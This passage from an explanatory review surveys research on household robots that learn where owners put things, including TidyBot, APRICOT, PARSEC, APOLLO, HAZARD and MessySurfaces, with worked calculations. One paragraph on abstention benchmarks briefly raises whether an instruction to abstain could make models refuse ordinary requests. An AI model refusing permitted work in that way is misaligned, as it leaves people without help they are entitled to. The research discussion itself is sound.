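Wu and colleagues asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare TidyBot's placements with those of the CLIP embeddings, the strongest alternative. Participants saw an owner's example placements and judged which method's placements of new objects fit those examples better, without knowing which method was which. They preferred TidyBot's in 46.9% of 960 comparisons and the embeddings' in 19.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. In scenarios that sorted objects by function, they preferred TidyBot's in 60.0% of comparisons and the embeddings' in 11.2%.

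The participants were judging whether the placements fit somebody else's examples. Their answers are good evidence that TidyBot interprets a person's examples much as other people do, but not that it would satisfy the owner, who might have arranged the room for a reason no onlooker would guess.

The robot trials used eight scenarios with ten objects each. The robot cleaned up each one three times, making 240 objects in total, and put 85.0% of them in the correct receptacle. Its overhead cameras located 92.5% of the objects. CLIP assigned the right category to 95.5% of those, the LLM then chose the right receptacle and way of handling for 100%, and the robot carried out the movement successfully for 96.2%. Multiplying these rates gives the overall result:

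0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 ≈ 0.85

So the cameras missed 18 objects, CLIP mislabeled about 10 and the robot mishandled about 8. None of the losses came from choosing the wrong receptacle, but that choice was easy. By this stage the robot already has a category from the summary, such as "fruit", and the LLM has little to do but look up where the summary puts fruit. Writing rules that suited the test objects was harder, and the rules apparently did so in all eight scenarios. The text benchmark has twelve times as many scenarios, so it is a better guide to how often the rules would fail to suit the objects.

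The researchers also simplified the physical task in the trials by programming in the location of every receptacle and giving the robot its examples as text. The three kinds of failure would matter differently to an owner. An object that the cameras miss stays on the floor, where the owner can find it, but one that CLIP mislabels goes to the wrong receptacle, which in some of the scenarios could be a trash can or recycling bin.

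### When several rules fit the same examples

Two rules fit the four placements of shirts and socks equally well. The owner may be putting light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, or putting dark shirts in the closet and everything else in the drawer. Both rules put the white and beige shirts in the drawer, but only the first puts the black and navy socks in the closet. TidyBot writes down one rule and acts on it, without recording the alternative.

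Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, measured how much this matters. They generated 100 test cases in which a simulated person puts groceries in a fridge. Each case has two demonstrations and a hidden preference, which may include exceptions or conditions. A TidyBot-style summary recovered the preference in 35% of cases. APRICOT, which can ask the user questions, recovered it in 58%, asking about two questions per case on average. The summary did as well as two simpler systems that also asked questions when the demonstrations consistently showed each category in the same place, but it fell behind them when the examples varied more and the preferences became more complex.

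The 35% is not directly comparable with TidyBot's 91.2%, because a case counts as solved only if every placement satisfies the preference. Each case has six groceries to put away, so a robot that got each one right 84% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 35% of cases (0.84⁶ ≈ 0.35). Even so, a system that is right about most individual objects can often be wrong about what the person wants.

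APRICOT writes five candidate rules that fit the demonstrations and plans an arrangement for each. It then checks whether any one arrangement would be good enough whichever rule is true. For each arrangement, it calculates an expected disadvantage:

expected disadvantage = sum over the rules of (probability of the rule × how much worse the arrangement does under that rule than the best one available)

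Suppose the two clothing rules are equally likely. If the robot has only the white and beige shirts, both rules lead to the same arrangement, so the expected disadvantage is 0 and it doesn't need to ask. If it has a white shirt and black socks, the arrangement based on the light-and-dark rule places both objects correctly if that rule is true, but only one if the other rule is. Its expected disadvantage is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is above APRICOT's cutoff of 0.07, so it would ask the yes-or-no question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The answer to "Do you keep black socks in the closet?" would show which rule is true.

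This approach would suit a program that deletes files, since it asks the owner only when the answer would change what the program does. However, the program would need to give lost files more weight, and it could only ask about rules it had already generated. In 26% of APRICOT's failures, none of the five candidate preferences matched the true one.

Another 19% of its failures came from disagreements about what words mean. For example, the researchers' simulated person stored tomatoes with the vegetables, while the LLM classed them as fruit. A written rule can't be more precise than the categories it names, and owners have their own ideas about what counts as a "work document" or "junk".

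Real arrangements also follow rules less neatly than those in TidyBot's benchmark. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) reports that a variant of TidyBot running on GPT-4 placed 44% of objects correctly when tested on arrangements that people had made themselves.

The benchmark does not test whether TidyBot can recognize that an object should stay where it is, because every object in it has a correct place to be put. It also counts all errors equally, so its scores do not reflect a risk specific to rules. A wrong rule can misplace everything it covers, while a mistake by a method that copies the most similar example may misplace only one object. Two systems with the same average accuracy could therefore differ greatly in the worst loss they might cause.

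### Later tests

TidyBot's scores come from language models of 2022 and 2023, so they are now dated. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) reran TidyBot's benchmark with a method that has an LLM reason about what each receptacle is for and treats the owner's placements as part of the context. It scored 91.4%, against 90.7% for TidyBot when averaged the same way. The difference is too small to mean much, but the result shows that a one-line summary is not the only way to reach this level. The newer method did somewhat better on attributes, scoring 88.8% against 85.6%.

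Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, gave several open models the benchmark's human-written summaries, so the models had to apply a rule but not find one. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.82 out of 1 on new objects, and 0.95 after extra training on an unrelated task, building patterns on a grid. Two newer models from the same family scored zero. They had often failed to answer in the required format on the grid task and may have done so here too, in which case their scores are little evidence of whether they understood the rules.

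*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different benchmark to give a more informative test of whether stating the rule first helps. The researchers show a model three demonstrations of how a simulated person does things around the house, then give it a vague instruction in a new room. The latest version of the paper tests models from 2026, including GPT-5.5. The researchers count how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to correct the model's plan. For preferences about where things go and how to handle them, the correct plan has about 16 actions on average. GPT-5.5 needed 6.1 corrections when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first stated the person's preference, and 0.1 when the researchers told it the true preference.

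Stating a preference first still helps newer models, and most of the remaining error still comes from getting the preference wrong. But the improvement may come mainly from telling the model to infer a preference, rather than from having it write the preference down. When Xu and colleagues told models to infer the preference but output only the plan, that instruction alone produced most of the improvement. TidyBot's experiment could not separate the two effects, because its examples-only prompt never told the LLM to look for a preference.

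GPT-5.5 named the correct preference 92.5% of the time with the demonstrations and 82.0% without them. It could therefore guess most preferences from common sense alone, a far larger share than in TidyBot's benchmark, so these invented people were probably more conventional than TidyBot's owners. GPT-5.5 also had the advantage of exact written records of each action. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched the demonstrations on video, named 63.3% of the preferences correctly.

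*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that reasoning in words doesn't always help a model find a rule. In its experiments, eight LLMs tried to infer the hidden rules of four games from examples. Models that reasoned at length did worse on the unusual rules than models that answered directly. The paper attributes this to mistaken intermediate steps, which can cause errors in the steps that follow. Those models are now old too, but a mistaken summary in TidyBot can cause errors in the same way, because every later placement depends on it.

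Correct placements also don't prove that a model has found the right rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models often predicted new examples correctly but could not state the general rule behind them. A robot could put away white and beige shirts correctly for months under either of the two clothing rules, and the owner still would not know what it will do with black socks. TidyBot's rule, however, is written in plain English, so an owner who reads that paper napkins and paper towels go in the trash might think to add an exception for drawings.

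## PARSEC and APOLLO: one person's arrangements and the objects to leave alone

A robot that works in the same home for months can watch its owner fill the same shelves many times. This gives it more evidence than the few placements TidyBot starts from, but the evidence is messier because people don't always put a thing in the same place. The PARSEC benchmark tests how well a robot can use such a history. APOLLO, a later system, does slightly better on PARSEC than earlier methods and can also decide that an object should not be put away.

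### Six arrangements of the same shelves

Ramachandruni and Chernova introduced PARSEC in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. They hired 75 online workers and kept the data from the 72 who passed attention checks. Each person arranged six different sets of objects in one virtual environment, such as a pantry, a fridge or a display shelf. The study covers 15 environments and 93 kinds of object.

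Each test removes some or all of the objects from one of a person's six arrangements. The robot sees what is left and the person's other five arrangements, and has to put the missing objects back where the person had them.

Earlier arrangements and the objects already on the shelves can complement each other as evidence. In one example, a user has kept peanut butter on different shelves at different times, so the earlier arrangements don't settle where it goes. But this user likes to keep sandwich ingredients together, and there is already bread on the bottom-left shelf, which suggests that the peanut butter belongs there.

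Ramachandruni and Chernova also compared five real users of a fridge with two invented ones who followed fixed rules, like the owners in TidyBot's benchmark. The real users were less consistent from one arrangement to the next. The comparison is small, but it suggests that a method tested only on invented owners will appear to work better than it would in a home.

The workers also left some objects out, because their sets included random household objects and the instructions were to arrange only the ones they considered relevant. PARSEC does not use these omissions. It takes the missing objects from those the person placed, so every object the robot has to deal with belongs somewhere.

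Ramachandruni and Chernova's method, ContextSortLM, has an LLM write rules for each of the five earlier arrangements. When prompted again, the LLM merges the rules into one structured list, which can give an object several acceptable places. It then uses the list and the current contents of the shelves to complete a short program that places the missing objects. One weakness is that a single odd placement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can end up in the list as a preference.

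### What the scores compare

Collin and Ayub, who developed APOLLO, report these average placement accuracies on PARSEC:

| Method | Evidence about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Five arrangements and the current shelves | 0.61 |
| APOLLO's embedding model alone | Five arrangements and the current shelves | 0.59 |
| ContextSortLM | Five arrangements and the current shelves | 0.59 |
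| APRICOT without questions | Five arrangements and the current shelves | 0.53 |
| TidyBot variant | One arrangement, chosen at random | 0.44 |

The last row tests a variant of TidyBot, not the original system, which scored 91.2% on its own benchmark. TidyBot works from a single example, so Ramachandruni and Chernova picked one of the five arrangements at random and had the LLM write its rules from that. The variant ignores the other four arrangements and whatever is already on the shelves. If the chosen arrangement is from the day the peanut butter was on the top shelf, the variant cannot detect that this was unusual.

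The row for APRICOT better shows what TidyBot's approach can do here. Without its questions, APRICOT resembles TidyBot in having an LLM summarize the user's arrangements in words, but it sees all five arrangements and the current shelves. The extra evidence probably accounts for much of the rise from 0.44 to 0.53. The remaining gap to 91.2% probably has more to do with the people, who were less systematic than TidyBot's invented owners.

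The variant also leaves out the most distinctive part of APRICOT, which is how it chooses its questions. Wang and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one rule is certain and highest when all the rules are equally likely. With five equally likely rules it is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Suppose the answer to one question would be yes under two of the rules and no under the other three. On average, the remaining entropy would be:

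2/5 × log₂ 2 + 3/5 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.35 bits

The question therefore gives about 0.97 bits of information. A question that separates one rule from the other four gives 0.72, so APRICOT would ask the first. It predicts the answers by having an LLM play a user with each of the five preferences. PARSEC has no way to answer questions, so the 0.53 doesn't show how well the full system would do.

Methods that learn mainly from other people did much worse. Abdo and colleagues' collaborative filtering scored 0.28. NeatNet also scored 0.28, even in an easier version of the test where it had trained on other people's arrangements of the same furniture. But there were only about five people per environment, and both methods need many more.

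All these scores count only the person's actual arrangement as correct, even though someone who keeps peanut butter in two places might be happy with either. To allow for this, Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 people to look at a user's earlier arrangements and judge whether each method's result matched that user's preferences perfectly. On a single column of identical shelves, raters accepted 45.2% of APRICOT's arrangements, 40.5% of ContextSortLM's and 21.4% of the TidyBot variant's. In environments with several types of surface, they accepted 60.7% of ContextSortLM's arrangements but 7.1% of APRICOT's, perhaps because APRICOT tended to crowd similar things together.

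The raters tolerated most differences in placement. They objected mainly when an irrelevant item took up a handy shelf or a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. An accuracy of 0.61 therefore probably understates how many placements an owner would accept, though the raters did not know the users and could only guess.

Evidence about one person also helps more with some objects than with others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, asked 200 people where they keep 15 everyday objects and how fixed each place is, and used the answers to simulate households. For things with a fixed place, such as toothbrushes, a model given the resident's personality scores predicted the room no better than one based on the average household (78.0% against 78.4%). For things that move around, such as chargers, the personalized model was right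 61.0% of the time, against 47.8% for the other. But even for these objects, human judges preferred the personalized prediction in only 36.3% of comparisons, excluding ties. Personality scores are a crude substitute for watching someone fill a shelf, but the pattern makes sense, and a child's drawing surely belongs with the objects that have no fixed place.

### How APOLLO scores a surface

APOLLO's embedding model uses no data from other people and no language model. Collin and Ayub train a new one for each user and environment, on that user's five arrangements alone. They hide up to six objects at a time from an arrangement, and the model learns to put them back. It is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. To decide where object x should go, it gives every surface s a score:

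score(x, s) = o(x) · v(s) + b(s)

v(s) = e(s) + c(s) + α(s) × g

Here o(x) is the object's embedding, v(s) represents the surface in its current state, and b(s) is a single number that can favor a surface regardless of the object. The dot means the same as in the formula for collaborative filtering. The list v(s) has three parts. The first, e(s), is the surface's own embedding, which reflects what this user has tended to put there. The second, c(s), is the average embedding of the objects on the surface now, so a mug is more likely to go on a shelf that already holds teacups if mugs and teacups have similar embeddings. The third, g, summarizes the whole scene, and α(s), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the scene matters for this surface.

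The model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. If a mug scores 2.0 for the top shelf, 1.8 for the middle shelf and 0.5 for the bottom shelf, the three powers are 7.39, 6.05 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11.

APOLLO then looks at the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities:

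margin = 0.49 − 0.40 = 0.09

If the margin is below a cutoff, APOLLO uses an LLM to place the object, with the same kind of prompt as ContextSortLM. The cutoff on PARSEC is 0.15, so the LLM would decide where the mug goes. On APOR, the second benchmark, the cutoff is 0.05, so the embedding model would put the mug on the top shelf without using the LLM.

The margin shows whether the top two surfaces are nearly tied, not whether the best one is likely to be right. Suppose the model gives one of 14 possible surfaces a probability of 0.22 and the others 0.06 each. The margin is 0.16, which is large enough that the LLM would not be used on PARSEC, even though the model's own estimate gives the choice a 78% chance of being wrong.

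On PARSEC, APOLLO passed about 23% of objects to the LLM and took less than a quarter of ContextSortLM's running time. Its lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much, especially since Collin and Ayub chose the cutoffs by trying different values on the methods' predictions and describe no separate data for checking the choice. More interestingly, with five arrangements by the person whose preferences it was predicting, the embedding model alone did about as well as ContextSortLM, which combined the same five arrangements with the general knowledge of homes in a 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer LLM might well do better.

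### The option to leave an object unplaced

Collin and Ayub built APOR to test what PARSEC omits. APOR adds the choice UNPLACED to the list of surfaces. The embedding model gives UNPLACED its own embedding and score, as it does for a shelf, so the model can learn from a user's history which objects that user tends to leave unplaced.

A robot chooses UNPLACED when it predicts that this user would not include the object in their arrangement of the room. The label doesn't mean that the robot is unsure or indicate what should happen to the object next. A user might leave a frying pan out of the arrangement because it belongs in the kitchen, or a broken lamp because it belongs in the bin.

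An LLM, Gemma, simulated the 30 users in APOR, three for each of ten styles of organizing. "Cluttercore" users display as much as they can, "low reach" users keep everything at a height they can get to, and "exclusionist" users are very selective. Each user has five rooms with three to six pieces of furniture, and six arrangements of each room.

For each method, APOR gives one score for objects that have a place, one for objects the robot should leave unplaced, and one for all of them together. The last row of the table is an estimate for a robot that never puts anything away, which Collin and Ayub did not include:

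| Method | Objects with a place | Objects to leave | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| APOLLO's embedding model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Always abstaining (estimate) | 0 | 1 | about 0.30 |

The LLM was better than the embedding model at placing objects but much worse at leaving them alone. It may have placed them better partly because APOR has 581 kinds of object, and five arrangements of up to 20 objects can include at most 100 of them. The embedding model has no information about an object this user has never handled, while an LLM can still predict where a colander, for example, usually goes.

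The estimate for always abstaining comes from the share of objects the robot should leave alone, which averages about 30% across the ten styles. A robot that did nothing would therefore have scored higher overall than ContextSortLM. The embedding model beat doing nothing by about 0.08, so it had learned something about these users. But for exclusionist users, who leave out 72% of the objects, its score of 0.77 is only slightly better than doing nothing.

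The share of objects to leave was also partly a design choice. Gemma left out so many objects that Collin and Ayub kept only a random 40% of them. This lowered the share from what must have been about a third of all objects to 17%. The share is higher in the tests because many of the objects with a place are already on their surfaces. A different percentage would have changed the overall scores and might have changed how the methods ranked. The separate scores for the two groups of objects depend less on this choice, so they are better evidence, but only of how Gemma simulates people. Collin and Ayub warn that APOR is not validated data on human preferences.

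The score of 0.56 measures recall, and there is no matching figure for precision, so a model that abstained far too often could have scored the same. For objects that did have a place, the scores don't distinguish between putting them on the wrong shelf and failing to put them away.

APOLLO hands uncertain cases to the LLM, which is worse than the embedding model at leaving objects alone. On APOR, it handed over 57% of objects. Compared with using the embedding model alone, this raised the placement score from 0.17 to 0.25 but lowered the abstention score from 0.56 to 0.47, so the total hardly changed. This approach is reasonable if the worst outcome is a mug on the wrong shelf, but a program that deletes files should keep any file it is uncertain about.

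Collin and Ayub also tested scenes in which some objects were already on the wrong surface, and the scores changed little. With two of ten objects misplaced, ContextSortLM's overall score fell from 0.243 to 0.229 and the embedding model's from 0.370 to 0.369.

### Why language models rarely abstain

ContextSortLM's weak abstention may be partly due to its instructions. Its designers wrote it for PARSEC, where everything has a place, and Collin and Ayub later added UNPLACED to its options. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found that instructions make a very large difference. They gave models that plan a robot's actions 6,069 images, each paired with a command that the robot should not simply carry out. Some commands were impossible, and others depended on something the robot could not know, such as "Hand me my favorite drink" in front of several drinks.

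The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. When several objects fit the description, the models almost always picked one and carried on, abstaining only 2.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning but only 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. More reasoning may have given it more opportunity to find a workaround.

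The researchers then added a paragraph to the prompt saying that abstaining was valid and listing when to do it. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. So models from early 2026 could recognize most of these situations but did not treat them as reasons to stop unless told to. But every instruction in the benchmark called for abstaining, so a robot that refused all requests would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not test whether the new prompt also made the models refuse ordinary requests.

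### Reasons for putting things where they go

The methods above predict where a person will put something without explaining why. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons, which they call constructs:

| Construct | What it means |
|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | Items go where they fit best in the room |
| Habitual convenience | Items in frequent use are easy to reach |
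| Semantic coherence | Items for the same task or context go together |
| Commonsense appropriateness | Items go where most people would look for them |

In their study, 63 people arranged objects in a virtual kitchen and living room, then rated their satisfaction with the result and their agreement with 12 statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the constructs. Scoring one standard deviation higher on either spatial practicality or semantic coherence was associated with roughly triple the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. The effect of habitual convenience was smaller, and that of commonsense appropriateness was not statistically significant.

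Fashae and colleagues then had a planner arrange ten objects for each of four participants, weighting the constructs by that person's answers. It chose the same receptacle as the participant for 40% to 90% of the objects, and matched more often in kitchens than in living rooms. In both living rooms, it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl. Four hand-picked cases can't establish how accurate the method is, but they show that an arrangement can score well on sensible criteria and still look absurd.

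None of the four constructs captures attachment to an object. The nearest is probably habitual convenience, which the planner scores highest when an object's accessibility matches how often people use it. Nobody uses a dead relative's watch, so this construct would favor the least accessible place in the room, even though the owner might want the watch on the mantelpiece.

Participants could also describe other reasons in their own words. They mentioned looks, other people in the household and personal constraints such as their height, but Fashae and colleagues don't report attachment as a theme. This is only weak evidence that attachment doesn't affect where people put things, because the objects were generic items such as a candle, a puzzle box and some Legos, and none belonged to the participants. PARSEC has the same limitation. One of its users kept mementos together on a shelf, but each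 memento was only a text label, with no history that could make it matter more than another.

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) do treat attachment as a separate matter. In *EgoAsk*, they list an object's emotional value, along with its owner, uses and usual place, as things a robot has to learn about a particular person. They argue that a model can't reliably infer these things from an object's appearance, so their robot asks about objects while the owner is handling them.

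Other robots leave objects alone for reasons closer to retention value than APOR's UNPLACED. The robot in *MessyNav* (2026) moves things out of its way as it drives through cluttered rooms. It uses a model prompted to leave an object in place if the object is fragile, carefully arranged, expensive or hard to replace. The model has to judge this from the scene, without any record of what the owner has kept or thrown away. It might well spare a vase or a half-built model ship, but a drawing on the floor looks cheap and carelessly placed, so to spare it the model would have to infer that nobody can buy another one.

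## MessySurfaces and HAZARD: judging what an object is worth by common sense

Two projects from 2023 and 2024 deal with what objects are worth as well as where they go. HAZARD has simulated agents rescue objects from a disaster and gives them the value of each one. In MessySurfaces, a system has to judge from photographs whether to leave an object on a cluttered surface alone, clean it, put it away or throw it out.

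### Rescuing objects with known values

In *HAZARD Challenge*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) put an agent in simulated rooms that are on fire or flooding, or outdoors in a strong wind. For each fire or flood, they picked 4 kinds of object at random from a list of 22 and made every object of those kinds a target. The agent has to find the targets and put them somewhere safe, such as a bag it carries or a shopping cart, before time runs out. Meanwhile the fire spreads, the water rises, or the wind blows things down the road.

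The researchers set a value in advance for each kind of object. In their examples, a bag or backpack is worth 5, while a hairbrush, an apple or a basket is worth 1. Their conference slides, *HAZARD* (2024), also show a bottle worth 5 and a toothbrush worth 1. The numbers seem arbitrary, since few people would go back into a burning house for a bottle, but the test only requires some objects to be worth more than others. The prompt for an LLM-controlled agent lists each target's value, distance and temperature, and includes the rule that the score depends on the total value saved.

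The main score is the rescued value rate:

rescued value rate = value of the rescued objects ÷ initial value of all the targets

An object loses half its value if it catches fire, or if it isn't waterproof and the water covers it. Suppose the targets are two bags worth 5 each and three hairbrushes worth 1 each, for a total of 13. An agent that saves an undamaged bag, a bag that has caught fire, and a hairbrush scores (5 + 2.5 + 1) ÷ 13, or about 65%. An agent that saves the three hairbrushes rescues just as many objects but scores 3 ÷ 13, or about 23%.

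Plain accuracy gives the same score to a robot that throws away a drawing and one that puts a charger in the wrong drawer. Weighting objects by value corrects this. If the drawing is worth 5 and the mug, receipt and charger are worth 1 each, the first robot scores 3 out of 8, and the second scores 7 out of 8 even if it gets no credit for the charger.

These are the rescued value rates, in percent, when the simulator identified every visible object for the agent:

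| How the agent chose what to do | Fire | Flood | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest target first | 35.4 | 18.5 | 0.2 |
| A random target each time | 53.1 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Search through many simulated plans | 75.9 | 43.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-13b | 70.2 | 42.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.9 | 44.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 45.7 | 31.1 |

GPT-4 did best without any training on the task, though its lead over the search program was small except in wind. When the agent had to recognize objects with a vision model, GPT-4's score fell to 67.7% in fire and 38.2% in flood.

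In one fire scene, GPT-4 had a choice between a nearby apple worth 1 and two bags worth 5 each. The apple had reached 71°C and the closer bag 54°C, so it chose the farther bag, which was at 50°C and less likely to burn before the agent arrived. It was worse at predicting movement. In one windy scene, the LLM sent the agent after a backpack because it was valuable and close, but the wind carried it away. In another case, the LLM favored one hairbrush in its reasoning but named a different one in its final answer.

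The rescued value rate also rewards speed. In the fires, GPT-4 took about 160 steps for each object it rescued, compared with 236 for the agent that chose targets at random, so it would probably have outscored that agent even if it had ignored the values. Zhou and colleagues did not include a comparison with the values hidden from GPT-4, which would have shown how much they affected its choices. The prompt may also have misled the models with its warning that objects "lose their value" once they start burning, because the scoring takes away only half. A model that took the warning literally would save two hairbrushes instead of a burning bag and score half a point less.

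*Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments* (Jang, Rho and colleagues, 2026) used the fire and flood tests again to evaluate MuSix, a system that keeps updating its predictions as conditions change. MuSix scored 43.7% in fire and 49.8% in flood. The four other methods tested scored between 38.5% and 42.2% in fire, and all came within a point of MuSix in flood. Every method used a small open model with 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do. The scores also aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. MuSix averaged 1,466 steps in the fires, about nine times GPT-4's figure, which suggests the two groups counted steps differently.

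Jang and colleagues also gave their agents the objects' values, so HAZARD tests whether an agent can act on values it already has. An agent could get a perfect score without being able to judge what anything is worth. The values apply to whole categories, so a bag full of old letters counts the same as an empty one.

A newer benchmark, *FireGround* (2026), has robots fight fires as well as rescue people. It scores the share of the damage that the robot prevents:

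saved value ratio = (value left with the robot − value left without it) ÷ (initial value − value left without the robot)

If a house starts with a value of 100, an unchecked fire would reduce that to 40, and the robot keeps it at 85, the ratio is (85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 75%. "Value" here is the sum of the objects' remaining durability, so the ratio measures how much physical damage the robot prevented. A child's drawing counts for no more than a blank sheet of the same paper.

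### Looking closer at the Lego car

Kwon and colleagues give their system no values. Their main example is a desk with a Lego sports car on it, partly hidden behind a bag. A robot with orders to clean the desk could take the car apart and put the bricks away, or leave it on display. The right choice depends on details that a photograph of the whole desk may not show, so the system collects more information before it decides:

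1. **It lists the objects.** A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, describes the scene. In the experiments, the researchers supplied a correct list of the objects' names.
2. **It asks what would change the decision.** An LLM reasons about the appropriate way to treat each object, then writes a yes-or-no question. A toy car should go away but a model that somebody built should stay out, so the LLM asks whether the car is made of Lego.
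3. **It takes a close-up.** The LLM chooses to photograph the object from the front, back, left, right or top. To find out whether an opaque mug is empty, for example, it would choose the top.
4. **It answers the question.** The VLM looks at the close-up and answers yes, no or unknown. The system adds the answer to its notes, and can then ask another question.
5. **It chooses an action.** The LLM reads the notes and picks the best option from a list.

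Unlike APRICOT, which asks the user, this system answers its own questions by taking photographs. The prompt therefore limits the LLM to questions that a photograph could answer, and specifically rules out asking whether somebody is using the object.

### How MessySurfaces tests it

To build MessySurfaces, the researchers asked 51 people to photograph cluttered surfaces, then to take close-ups of four to six objects on each from the same five angles. The dataset contains 308 objects on 70 surfaces, of which 45 are office desks and the rest are kitchen counters, bathroom counters and various tables. The close-ups matter because, for 68% of the objects on average, the wide photograph did not show enough to answer the question.

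Each object comes with one multiple-choice question. An LLM generated five states the object could be in, then wrote an action for each. A scrunchie, for example, might be neatly coiled, tangled with other things, stained, damaged or holding cables together. If it is neatly coiled, the robot should leave it alone, and if it is damaged, the robot should repair or replace it.

Five annotators looked at all the photographs of an object and chose the best option. The most popular answer counted as correct, and if two answers tied, both did. The researchers dropped 16 of the original 324 questions because most annotators thought none of the options fit.

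The annotators were online workers in the US and UK, not the people who owned the surfaces, so a correct answer is what most strangers consider appropriate after looking at an object. This suits a test of common sense, but the owner might have wanted something else.

The system ran for five rounds with GPT-4 as the LLM. In one version a VLM called InstructBLIP answered the questions about the photographs, and in the other a person answered them, to simulate a nearly perfect VLM. The researchers compared the system with three simpler ones and averaged the results over both versions:

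| Compared with a system that | Average lead | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks no questions | 27.7 points | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Asks factual questions, such as "What color is the cup?" | 5 points | No (p > 0.05) |
| Takes no close-ups | 6 points | No (p > 0.05) |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 12.9%. This is the mean of these three leads, and most of it comes from the lead over asking no questions. That baseline is also the easiest to beat, because without questions the LLM has only a list of object names. The options differ mainly by the object's state, and the word "cup" doesn't indicate whether the cup is clean, stained or full of pens. The result shows that a system needs information about an object's state, but it is weak evidence for this system's way of getting it.

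Some of the individual steps have better evidence. People rated the LLM's questions as more useful and relevant for tidying than the factual ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Close-ups from the angles the LLM chose made 35.5% more questions answerable than the wide photograph did, but always photographing the object from the front did almost as well, at 31%. InstructBLIP answered with 52.0% accuracy from the wide photograph, 56.3% from the LLM's chosen angles and 56.7% from the front views.

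These accuracies come from InstructBLIP and the GPT-4 of 2023, which are several generations behind current models. A modern VLM would probably extract much more from the same photographs. The researchers noticed that their system came closer to human performance when a person answered its questions, so poor vision was part of the problem.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a robot arm on two surfaces with 11 objects in total. One resembled a child's play area, with a Lego car, a partly built train set and a structure made of MEGA Bloks, which are larger bricks for younger children. The other held trash to sort. The robot beat the simpler systems by 13.5 points in two comparisons and 18 in the third. These figures average results for the same 11 objects under two ways of answering the robot's questions, so the leads amount to about three or four choices out of 22. The researchers chose objects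 with an obvious right answer, programmed the robot's movements by hand and gave it every object's position. With a person answering its questions, the system did as well as a human who could see all the photographs.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The annotators agreed only 67% of the time on average. This matters more now than the models' scores, because people will still want different things even if the models improve.

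Suppose five people own identical cups with a faint stain. Three would leave the cup where it is and two would want it washed. A robot that treats every owner alike can satisfy at most three of them, whichever action it picks and however well it sees the stain. Over many objects, the limit for any commonsense prior is:

best possible score = average share of owners who want the most popular action

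If the 67% is the average share of annotators who chose the most popular answer, a robot that always gave that answer would satisfy about two people in three. Similarly, about 65% of annotators endorsed the placements of Housekeep's idealized agent. The 67% could instead be how often two annotators agreed. In that case the most popular answer would have had more support, perhaps around 80%, because the 67% would also reflect annotators who chose less popular answers and so agreed with others less often.

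Either way, the figure is only a rough guide to how much owners differ. Each option combined a state with an action, so two people who both dislike dust would still disagree if only one of them noticed it in the photograph, which would make the limit look lower than it is. But the annotators judged what was appropriate for a stranger's belongings, and owners may have more varied wishes about their own. The figure also counts every disagreement equally, even though most owners would mind a dusty keyboard much less than a lost keepsake.

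The human who could see all the photographs also got some questions wrong. To find out why, the researchers selected nine questions on which this person and the system had chosen the same wrong answer. They asked a participant whether a missing preference could explain each mistake and, if so, what it might be. The participant attributed eight of the nine mistakes to a missing preference. For example, the human tester and the system had both chosen to leave a slightly dusty keyboard alone, while most annotators wanted it cleaned. The participant suggested the missing preference was that objects should show no signs of dirt. In another question, both had chosen to trim a candle's burnt wick, and the missing preference was that a long wick doesn't matter because the candle will still light.

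The researchers used one of the eight questions to adjust the prompt, then added the preferences to the other seven. The LLM had gotten all seven wrong without the preferences but got six right with them, an 86% improvement.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could follow a stated preference, but not that preferences caused the original disagreements. The participant was trying to explain why the majority had chosen differently, so the preferences favored the majority's answers. The preferences also didn't describe any one owner. The missing ones were that some dust is acceptable on a game controller and that no dirt is acceptable on two keyboards and a mouse. A real owner might have such a rule for each object, but nobody asked the owners.

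All nine questions were about cleaning or arranging things, not whether to keep them or throw them away, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would disagree when a mistake is permanent. It does suggest that a robot could correct some ordinary mistakes with a single sentence from the owner, if the owner knows what to tell it.

### What the robot could see

The system could find evidence of an object's worth in the effort somebody had put into it, its condition and its contents.

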